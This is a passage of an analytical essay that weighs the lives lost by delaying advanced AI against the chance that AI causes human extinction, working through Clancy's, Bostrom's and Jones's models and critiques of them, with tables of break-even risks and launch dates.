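The last step, spreading a technology worldwide, can take the longest. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries, and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. Life expectancy worldwide was 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached by 1976. An AI doctor on a phone could spread much faster than a hospital, but a medicine that needs refrigeration, nurses and money would spread more slowly than the AI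 doctor. Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, which would be much faster than such benefits have spread in the past.

Delaying an AI model by a year can delay a cure by a full year, even when many steps lie between them. Suppose a model released in 2028 would lead to a cure in 2040. If the model arrives in 2029 and every later step takes as long as before, the cure arrives in 2041. The delay to patients is shorter if the idea would have waited in a queue anyway. If a trial centre has no free places until 2032, an idea may reach patients on the same day whether it arrives in 2028 or 2029. The growing backlogs suggest that some fields have such queues, so slower AI would delay their progress less. But it could also deprive those fields of better models for choosing which ideas to test first.

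### New models and existing ones

A government can limit new frontier models without stopping scientists from using existing ones. Restricting the use of existing models harms research in a different way. When Anthropic limited Fable 5's answers about biology, cancer researchers immediately lost some help, though the limits didn't delay any future model.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives some idea of how much is at stake in each case. Its economists analysed 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, surveyed 528 scientists and then modelled how much more research the same budget could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results, in which 1 means no change:

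| Field | Today's models, widely used | AI does all the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |

Chemistry gains less because scientists in laboratory fields spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. If that work didn't change, Amdahl's law would limit them to 2.5 times their present output, so in the model they can presumably replace some experiments with analysis. These results come from economists at Anthropic, which sells AI. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) stresses that the economists present them as scenarios, not forecasts. The model doesn't fully account for equipment costs or the quality of the hypotheses.

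Taken at face value, the figures support both sides. Chemists could use the models they already have to get between a seventh and a fifth of the eventual gain. A limit on new models would not affect that share, but it would delay most of the rest.

Scientists also seem to be some way from making full use of today's models. Someone who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week can do about 18 per cent more work, well short of the 41 per cent in Anthropic's scenario for chemistry. Scientists in Anthropic's survey rated generating ideas as the most important activity for new discoveries, but only 4.2 per cent of research sessions in Claude were spent on it. During a pause in new models, laboratories could therefore keep improving for a while by learning to use the existing ones more fully. How long this would last is unclear, especially in fields where today's models make so many mistakes that their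 output isn't worth checking.

### The price of one year

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI were certain to end all deaths unless it killed everyone, and a one-year delay postponed this by a full year, about 0.75 per cent of living people would die because of the delay. The delay would save the same expected number if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points.

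Other assumptions change the answer in proportion. The break-even point, in percentage points, is 0.75 multiplied by the length of the delay in years, the share of deaths AI would prevent, its chance of succeeding and the share of the benefit that arrives late. For a one-year delay:

| Assumption about the benefit | Expected deaths from the delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and the whole benefit is a year late | 62 million | 0.75 points |
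| AI prevents half of all deaths | 31 million | 0.375 points |
| AI would end all deaths but has a 50% chance of succeeding | 31 million | 0.375 points |
| AI ends all deaths, but only a tenth of the benefit is late | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
| Half of deaths, a 50% chance and a tenth late | 1.6 million | 0.019 points |

Ending all deaths is an extreme assumption, because it covers deaths from car crashes and murders as well as from disease and ageing. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and Anthropic's scenarios suggest that much more than a tenth of the eventual gain in research depends on better models. One-tenth is still plausible if trials and hospitals would have delayed most of that gain anyway, or if specialised models could supply it.

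The length of the delay matters just as much. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait between frontier models would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. If every medical benefit also came two months later, the delay would lead to about 10 million deaths under the first row's assumptions, and it would have to cut the risk by 0.125 percentage points to break even. A five-year delay would have to cut the risk by 3.75 points.

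Delaying AI's benefits leads to about the same number of additional deaths whether the benefits arrive suddenly or gradually. Suppose AI would prevent 2 million deaths in its first year, 4 million in the next and so on, until it prevented 40 million a year. If this starts a year late, AI prevents 2 million fewer deaths in each of twenty years, or 40 million in all. A one-year delay would also lead to 40 million additional deaths if AI prevented 40 million a year from the start. But when the benefits arrive gradually, some of the people who die because of the delay would not have been born when it began, so a calculation that counts only people now alive should leave them out.

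Counting years of life instead of deaths could lower the threshold. If a new treatment gives the people it saves an average of ten more years, while everyone dying would take an average of forty years from each person, a one-year delay breaks even at about 0.19 points instead of 0.75. If AI also stopped ageing, everyone might have centuries to lose, and the two thresholds would be much closer.

The calculation makes several assumptions about the catastrophe too:

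- It kills everyone. If it killed half of humanity, a delay would have to reduce its probability by twice as much to save the same number of people.
- People not yet born don't count. Including them would lower the threshold, perhaps enormously.
- AI's other effects, such as greater wealth or more wars, don't count either, and they could move the threshold in either direction.

Whether a delay meets the threshold also depends on a person's estimate of the total risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would need to believe that a year's delay would remove about a thirteenth of that risk to reach 0.75 points. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5 per cent could not reach 0.75 points even if the delay removed all the risk, but could still reach 0.075. If careless developers used the year to take the lead, the risk might rise, and the delay would then lead to more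 deaths both from AI and from slower medical progress.

### When science also creates dangers

The break-even calculation counts only one harm from scientific progress, the risk that AI kills everyone. Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is still worth having if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside extinction, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A little over half of that value comes from higher incomes and the rest from better health.

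Clancy estimates how dangerous science would have to be for a pause to be better by imagining a parent who can halt all science for a year. A pause would delay the technology for making such viruses, so the parent's child would live through one less year of danger. Without a pause, the grandchild's life would be about 0.125 per cent better from higher income and 0.261 per cent better from improved health. But if the child died in that extra year of danger, the grandchild would never be born. Because two lives are at risk, the parent would be indifferent if the yearly risk of death were half the total benefit, or about 0.2 per cent.

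Clancy's fuller models put the break-even point at 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year, somewhat more than the share of humanity that died because of COVID in 2021. To estimate the actual danger, he used a tournament in which 14 biosecurity experts and up to 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, debated such risks. The experts' answers imply an extra yearly risk of 0.0385 per cent, and the superforecasters' answers imply 0.0021 per cent. Both are well below the break-even point, so the benefits of science outweigh the danger on either forecast, provided engineered pandemics can't end civilisation.

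Including the risk of extinction changes the result. The experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent once the dangerous technology exists. At that level, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's longer-term future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the present world's welfare. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk over a hundred times smaller, which raises that threshold to about 20,000 to 100,000 years.

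Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being right, partly because biosecurity experts and futurists in an earlier exercise predicted between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks over a decade in which there was apparently one. He gives an even chance that the dangerous discoveries already exist, and an even chance that faster science would find defences sooner. Multiplying the chances that each of these three views is wrong, he gets about a 6 per cent chance that the extinction risk makes faster science harmful on balance. He concedes that the losses in that case could outweigh the gains in all the others, and recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

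His estimate doesn't measure what we would lose by slowing AI. He left out the dangers of AI, partly because companies drive its progress while universities do most basic biology. AI's progress since he last revised the paper, in May 2024, also gives reason to question his assumptions. He assumed a 2 per cent chance each year, mostly because of AI, of a change so great that past trends stop being a guide. The average benefit of science arrives after 74 years, and at 2 per cent a year there is about a 22 per cent chance that past trends will still hold by then. At 5 per cent a year, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. The dangers in his model begin after only 15 years, so the chance that past trends still hold when they begin falls less, from 74 to 46 per cent. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon therefore has less reason to trust the 60-to-70-fold return or to believe that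 the benefits outweigh the dangers.

In tests in mid-2026, OpenAI's model beat earlier models on most measures of biological knowledge relevant to misuse. This result bears on the assumption that the danger comes from new discoveries. If the dangerous discoveries already exist and AI makes them usable, slowing AI might protect people, but pausing university biology would not. Clancy's case for faster science would still hold, but it would give little support to faster AI.

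## How the answer changes with whose lives are counted

The break-even calculation for a one-year delay left out everyone who isn't alive yet. Including them changes the answer greatly. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In his 2026 paper on timing, he counted only people alive now and found that they would often gain from launching superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different sets of people.

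### Ten million years for one percentage point

On an impersonal view, delay wastes a vast number of potential lives. Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The group of galaxies around ours contains about 10 trillion stars. Bostrom calculates that if each supported 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives.

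He concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although this looks like a case for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay progress by decades at most. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is then worth as much as 10 million years of it, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

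People who care about friendship, character or art as well as happiness can accept this argument too, but only if they think a good life counts as much when billions of others are already good, and as much in the distant future as now. A steady discount rate greatly weakens the argument. At 1 per cent a year, a good year of life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of one today.

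The argument favours safety, and delay doesn't always make AI safer. If a pause let careless developers take the lead and raised the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would do as much harm, on this way of counting, as 10,000 years of waiting. Someone with an impersonal view should therefore care far more about whether a policy reduces the risk than about how long it takes.

The philosopher Toby Ord has asked when speeding up progress does lasting good. On a graph of how well humanity is doing each year until it dies out, the area under the line is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the line a year to the left. If something outside human control fixes the end, such as the death of the stars, humanity gains an extra year at its most advanced level. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some technology, faster progress may also bring that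 technology a year sooner. Everything, including extinction, then happens a year earlier, and the area stays the same.

Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, so Ord doubts that faster progress in general has much long-run value. He thinks it more promising to change which kinds of progress come first, as supporters of differential development propose.

### If AI inherits the future

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work with AI, objects that human extinction caused by AI need not leave the future empty. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would end civilisation on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone could still settle the galaxy. If they were conscious and had good lives, the future would contain an enormous amount of happiness. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, might then see the change as something like one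 generation replacing another. Barnett suspects that most people who cite Bostrom's argument in favour of delay really want to preserve the human species rather than maximise happiness.

He still thinks killing everyone now alive would be terrible. But if the far future is roughly as good either way, the argument depends on what living people stand to lose, and they lose from delay as well. He considers faster AI the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent, but accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks extinction likely.

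Barnett's objection defeats Bostrom's impersonal case for caution only if a future run by AI would be worth at least about as much as a human one. If it were worth 90 per cent as much on average, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would justify a million years of delay instead of 10 million, and a million years is still far longer than any delay being proposed. Barnett says that nobody has good evidence either way, and that the AI future could just as easily be better. But people know that they are conscious and can only guess whether their successors would be, so it is reasonable to expect less from a future without humans. How much less depends on the moral status of those successors.

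Wanting humanity to continue for its own sake isn't a mistake either. Barnett shows only that this wish doesn't follow from wanting the most happiness, and many people never claimed that it did.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive would live to benefit from settling the stars, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years. Bostrom called that a large disaster, but put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit, they have a great deal to gain, but they have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before life-extending technology arrives.

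The 2026 paper tries to strike that balance. Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery for a man with severe heart disease. The man may die on the operating table, but without the operation he faces a small risk every day until his heart fails. If the surgery works, he gains years of better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which writers who fear AI often use, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. He argues that everyone now alive is in a position similar to the patient's, because without superintelligence nearly all of them will die within several decades.

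The analogy leaves out one important difference. A failed heart operation kills only the patient who chose it, while a failed launch would also kill his children and prevent any grandchildren.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Let *x* be the risk that launching kills everyone. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard without superintelligence and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone who faces the same hazard *m* every year can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Without a launch, then, the average person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching gives *q*₁/*m*₁ years if it succeeds and none if it fails, which is (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ on average. Launching is better if

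*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the hazard would be about 0.07 per cent a year and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, of only 20 years:

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Highest risk worth taking |
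|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | The same | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | The same | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 40 | 60 | Ten times as good | 93% |

He told a reader that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number matters little if the gain is large, since 400 years would still allow a risk of 90 per cent. It matters much more whether medicine can stop ageing at all.

The formula also assumes that a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. One commenter pointed out that people might survive in inescapable servitude instead. Suppose half of all launches bring 1,400 good years, and one in twenty brings 1,400 years of misery, each ten times as bad as a good year is good. The misery would then cancel the entire gain.

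Even if we accept its assumptions, the formula is an argument only against a permanent ban. People who would accept superintelligence later need to know how long it is worth waiting.

### How long to wait

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk falls to

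(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. At that point, the expected gain from a little more safety work exactly matches the loss from a little more waiting. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105, and with hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400 the launch point is a risk of 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes eight months to fall that far.

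| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers are learning almost nothing, people die during the wait and the survivors face nearly the same danger. If researchers are learning very fast, they soon finish most of the work, so the wait can be short. Waiting longest makes sense when progress is between these extremes, the risk starts high, and each further year still removes a worthwhile part of it.

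Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of extra centuries of life much more than the value of the next few decades. At 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner. Even so, with the same discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, no future could be good enough to justify launching at a risk above 34 per cent, because a short wait would improve the chance of reaching it.

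Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom also accounts for this by giving each extra year of life a little less value than the one before. In the case with the doubled quality of life, this restores a wait of about 1.1 years.

Assuming a constant hazard of 1/40 makes waiting look more harmful than it is, because it means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 per cent, because most people are young or middle-aged and will probably die decades from now. Using 0.75 per cent in the formula, with the risk again falling by 10 per cent a year, lowers the launch point from 19 per cent to 6. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, the wait then rises from eight months to about eleven years. The people now alive would grow older during the wait, so their death rate would rise; at 1 per cent a year,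 the wait would be about nine years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but supporters and opponents of a pause disagree mostly about whether to wait several months or a decade.

### Fast to the harbour

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a superintelligent system that is ready to launch, then a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems. Until then, researchers can study only weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they could test it directly and use it to help with their work.

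In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away, and launching one today would carry a 20 per cent risk. The risk falls by 10 per cent a year until the system exists, then at 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Once the system exists, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months. But if developers could choose how fast to build it, they would do best to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By these figures, they would launch four years sooner than if they had waited five years for the system, but at a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 8.

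The strategy depends on the burst of progress and on developers being able to stop when it comes. If competition forces them to launch at once, they will have rushed through years of safety work without gaining a pause. If they are already close to superintelligence, hurrying saves little time. When the system exists from the start, the best pause in the same scenario is 1.3 years for a risk of 20 per cent and 4.1 years for a risk of 50 per cent.

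Using test results to decide when to launch could work better than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models a case in which nobody knows how risky the system is, but riskier systems fail tests more often. People should then launch sooner after several passes and later after several failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the risk slightly.

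Bostrom says that none of this implies support for a particular policy. No one controls the date of superintelligence, and an attempt to change it could go wrong in ways that his models leave out. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to the military. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. He worries least about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that leads now last only a few months.

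### The patient, her daughter and everyone after them

The launch point differs between people because it depends on the yearly chance of losing, during the wait, whatever each person is trying to protect. For the patient, that is her own life. On an impersonal view, it is humanity's whole future, which something other than AI might destroy first. The table assumes that the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Only the second row uses Bostrom's own figure for the yearly chance of loss. The figures for the patient, her daughter and humanity's future are illustrations.

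| What a person is trying to protect | Yearly chance of losing it by waiting | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's life, with about three years left | 33% | 76% | None |
| Everyone now alive, with Bostrom's hazard | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Everyone now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| The daughter's life | 0.3% by her early fifties | 2% | 21 years |
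| Humanity's whole future | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The daughter is thirty and healthy, and in this table she considers only her own life. Her answer is still closer to that of someone who counts all future generations than to her mother's. People can therefore favour a long delay without caring about the distant future, if they are young and expect to live through it.

On an impersonal view, waiting forever isn't best, because another disaster could strike civilisation first. If the total risk of such disasters were 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the best wait would fall from 29 years to about eight.

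*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the worry that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish people will accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Someone in the patient's position could decide to launch once a safer design was available, even if her daughter would still refuse the remaining risk.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He argues that moral views that give extra weight to helping the worst off favour an earlier launch.

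That argument works only if the worst off would share in the benefits. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would follow if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the extra years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, so almost no risk would be worth taking. Averages can also hide a serious injustice. If half of humanity could live for 1,400 years and the other half gained nothing, the average would be 720 years, and the first formula would allow a risk of 94 per cent. Half the world would then face that risk of death for no benefit. New medicines have usually taken decades to reach poor countries, so some inequality of this kind is likely, at least for a time.

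It is also unclear whether the old or the young are worse off, because old people have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just from having lived for less time.

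Some people think a life is complete at about seventy. On that view, old people lose little if they die before superintelligence arrives, while a failed launch could take most of a young person's life, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks this view is tempting mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the next year of life, but much weaker evidence that they would value another thousand years or risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

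People also care about their relatives' lives, which complicates these interests. The patient may want a delay to protect her daughter, while her daughter may want a cure as soon as possible to save her mother. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, but they may not, because many parents would give up their last years to protect a child, and few would want the child to risk death for them.

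Finally, Bostrom warns that if the people deciding are never very old or very sick, they may put off the launch for a few decades, and their successors may then do the same. The people who most wanted an earlier launch would have died in the meantime.

### What living people want

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks pacing is far too mild, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom chose to study only the living and postponed the analysis that would include future generations. He holds Bostrom responsible for deciding which question to answer first, even though Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the result literally. He also complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which raises the question of who may decide.

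Bostrom answered similar criticisms when readers discussed his paper online. He thinks philosophers can make progress on a complicated moral question by studying one part at a time, such as the person-affecting view. His earlier work did the same for the impersonal view. He also thinks governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. He conceded that people may well quote the paper in misleading ways.

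That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it doesn't answer another of Häggström's objections. Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, but living people also want other things. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations. A person-affecting view can count such wishes because the people who hold them exist now, without giving any weight to people who might never be born. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent. Bostrom replied to readers that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a study of existential risk, which he had set aside and may never write.

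Readers disagreed about how strong that wish is. One was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its simplest form.

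Even a modest concern for future generations would justify a much longer wait. One reader reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6. In every case Bostrom listed, the launch came at least four years later. That sacrifice would still leave these people with very long lives, so it is much easier to ask of them than of the patient.

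### Killing 97 per cent so that 3 per cent can live

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can be read as the share of humanity likely to die. A commenter applied this reading to a case where superintelligence is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, while the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The average person can then expect 42 years, two more than without superintelligence. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies gives the same average, so Bostrom's first formula treats the two as equally good.

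The commenter expects almost everyone to find the certain killing horrible. But people who care even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble even worse, because the killing would leave survivors who could have children, and a failed gamble would leave no survivors.

Bostrom gave three replies:

- The first formula shows only that life expectancy rises. It doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and his later models include some of what it leaves out.
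- Going out and killing a random part of humanity may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.
- A random selection gives everyone the same chance, but it leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live. People who care about equal outcomes may object to that.

The first reply addresses the number but not the comparison. In the later model, where people are more cautious, a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year leads to a launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent. The matching deal would kill a fifth of humanity for certain, and most people would still recoil from it. The second reply points to a real moral difference, but developers who launch a system that they think has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing technology to advance. The third gives some people a reason to prefer the gamble,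 because they think it better for everyone to share the same fate, even when that fate may be extinction.

### Medicine that doesn't need superintelligence

Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would greatly change the best date for superintelligence, just as a surgeon should consider whether a safer treatment might arrive while the patient can still wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

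He also models a world in which the death rate falls to its lowest level as soon as developers have a system ready to launch. In one scenario with a 50 per cent risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discount the future at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3, the best pause is 14.9 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in great detail and calculates how much a longevity breakthrough would matter, but never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has moved slowly so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late. But he accepted that a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI if people could become safe both individually and collectively.

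Paying for specialised medical AI could therefore save some living people directly and, by lowering the death rate, let the rest wait longer for a safer launch. Only the direct benefit would matter for the patient, who has about three years to live.

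## How much risk higher incomes and longer lives can justify

Bostrom's life-expectancy rule counts the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, while economists usually start with income. They ask how large a chance of losing everything a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

An extra £1,000 a year might let a poor family heat its home, while a millionaire might not notice it. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns each level of consumption a number for how good life is at that level. The function's curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At curvature 1, a tenfold rise in a person's consumption makes one more pound worth a tenth as much to them. At curvature 2 it is worth a hundredth as much, and at curvature 3 a thousandth.

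### Ten times richer or dead

Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 5 and death is worth 0. Suppose also that AI will either permanently make everyone's consumption ten times as high or kill everyone. If a year of the richer life is worth *U*, the gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of death is below 1 − 5/*U*.

At curvature 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69. A tenfold rise adds 2.30, so *U* is 7.30 and the highest acceptable risk is about 32 per cent. At curvature 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. A tenfold rise adds 0.9, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 15 per cent. Even endless doublings would add only 1 in total, so a year could never be worth more than 6, and no amount of wealth could justify a risk above 17 per cent.

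There is a ceiling because money can improve a life only by a limited amount, while extinction takes away all of its value. At curvature 2, a year at today's income already has five-sixths of the value of the best year that money could buy.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the income | For unlimited income | For ten times the income and twice as many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | No ceiling below 100% | 66% |
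| 1.5 | 21% | 29% | 61% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 55% |

In the last column, curvature hardly matters. Living twice as long doubles the value of a life, which would justify a 50 per cent risk even if nobody became richer.

### Growth at 10 per cent a year

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used this approach to ask when a society should keep developing AI and when it should stop. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He chose the extinction figure only as an illustration.

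Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore adds 10 per cent of a year's consumption, but on average it loses 1 per cent of a year of life, which is worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so the society should go ahead. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with their consumption, and the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

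At curvature 1, the society stops after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. At curvature 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the society shouldn't start, because even the first year loses more than it gains.

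People on different incomes would also choose differently. At curvature 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and would accept up to a 4 per cent risk for a year of 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 per cent for the same growth. The poorer person would accept more risk because extra money would do more for them, not because their life matters less.

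Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, incomes grow by 10 per cent or become infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, half the death rate |
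|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At curvature 2, infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent in Jones's model, compared with 17 per cent in the one-step example. Most of the difference comes from ordinary growth. People who get 2 per cent richer every year will eventually get most of the benefits of money anyway, so AI mainly brings those benefits forward. Without that growth, Jones's limit would be about 14 per cent.

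### Why longer lives count for more

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk at curvature 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much a rich person enjoys another pound. The patient with motor neurone disease would gain little from being ten times richer for her last three years, but a cure could give her decades.

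The case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should accept only a small risk, unless they think the benefit of extra income falls unusually slowly as people get richer.

Each extra year of life may also be worth less than the one before, though the value falls more slowly than it does for extra income. If the second half of a doubled lifespan were worth only half as much as the first, doubling it would justify a risk of 33 per cent instead of 50. Like Bostrom's first formula, Jones's limits compare adopting AI with never adopting it. He acknowledges that a society may do better to wait while safety work lowers the risk.

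In his model, caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With infinite income and curvature 2, discounting the future much less lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the death rate stays the same, because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, it raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

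That 91 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Both figures assume that later generations get longer lives only if society adopts AI now, so they are a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay.

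### Paying for safety

If companies are going to build AI anyway, society can pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with COVID-19, a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In response, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

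In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, without counting future generations. Counting a future generation as large as the present one raises this to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it.

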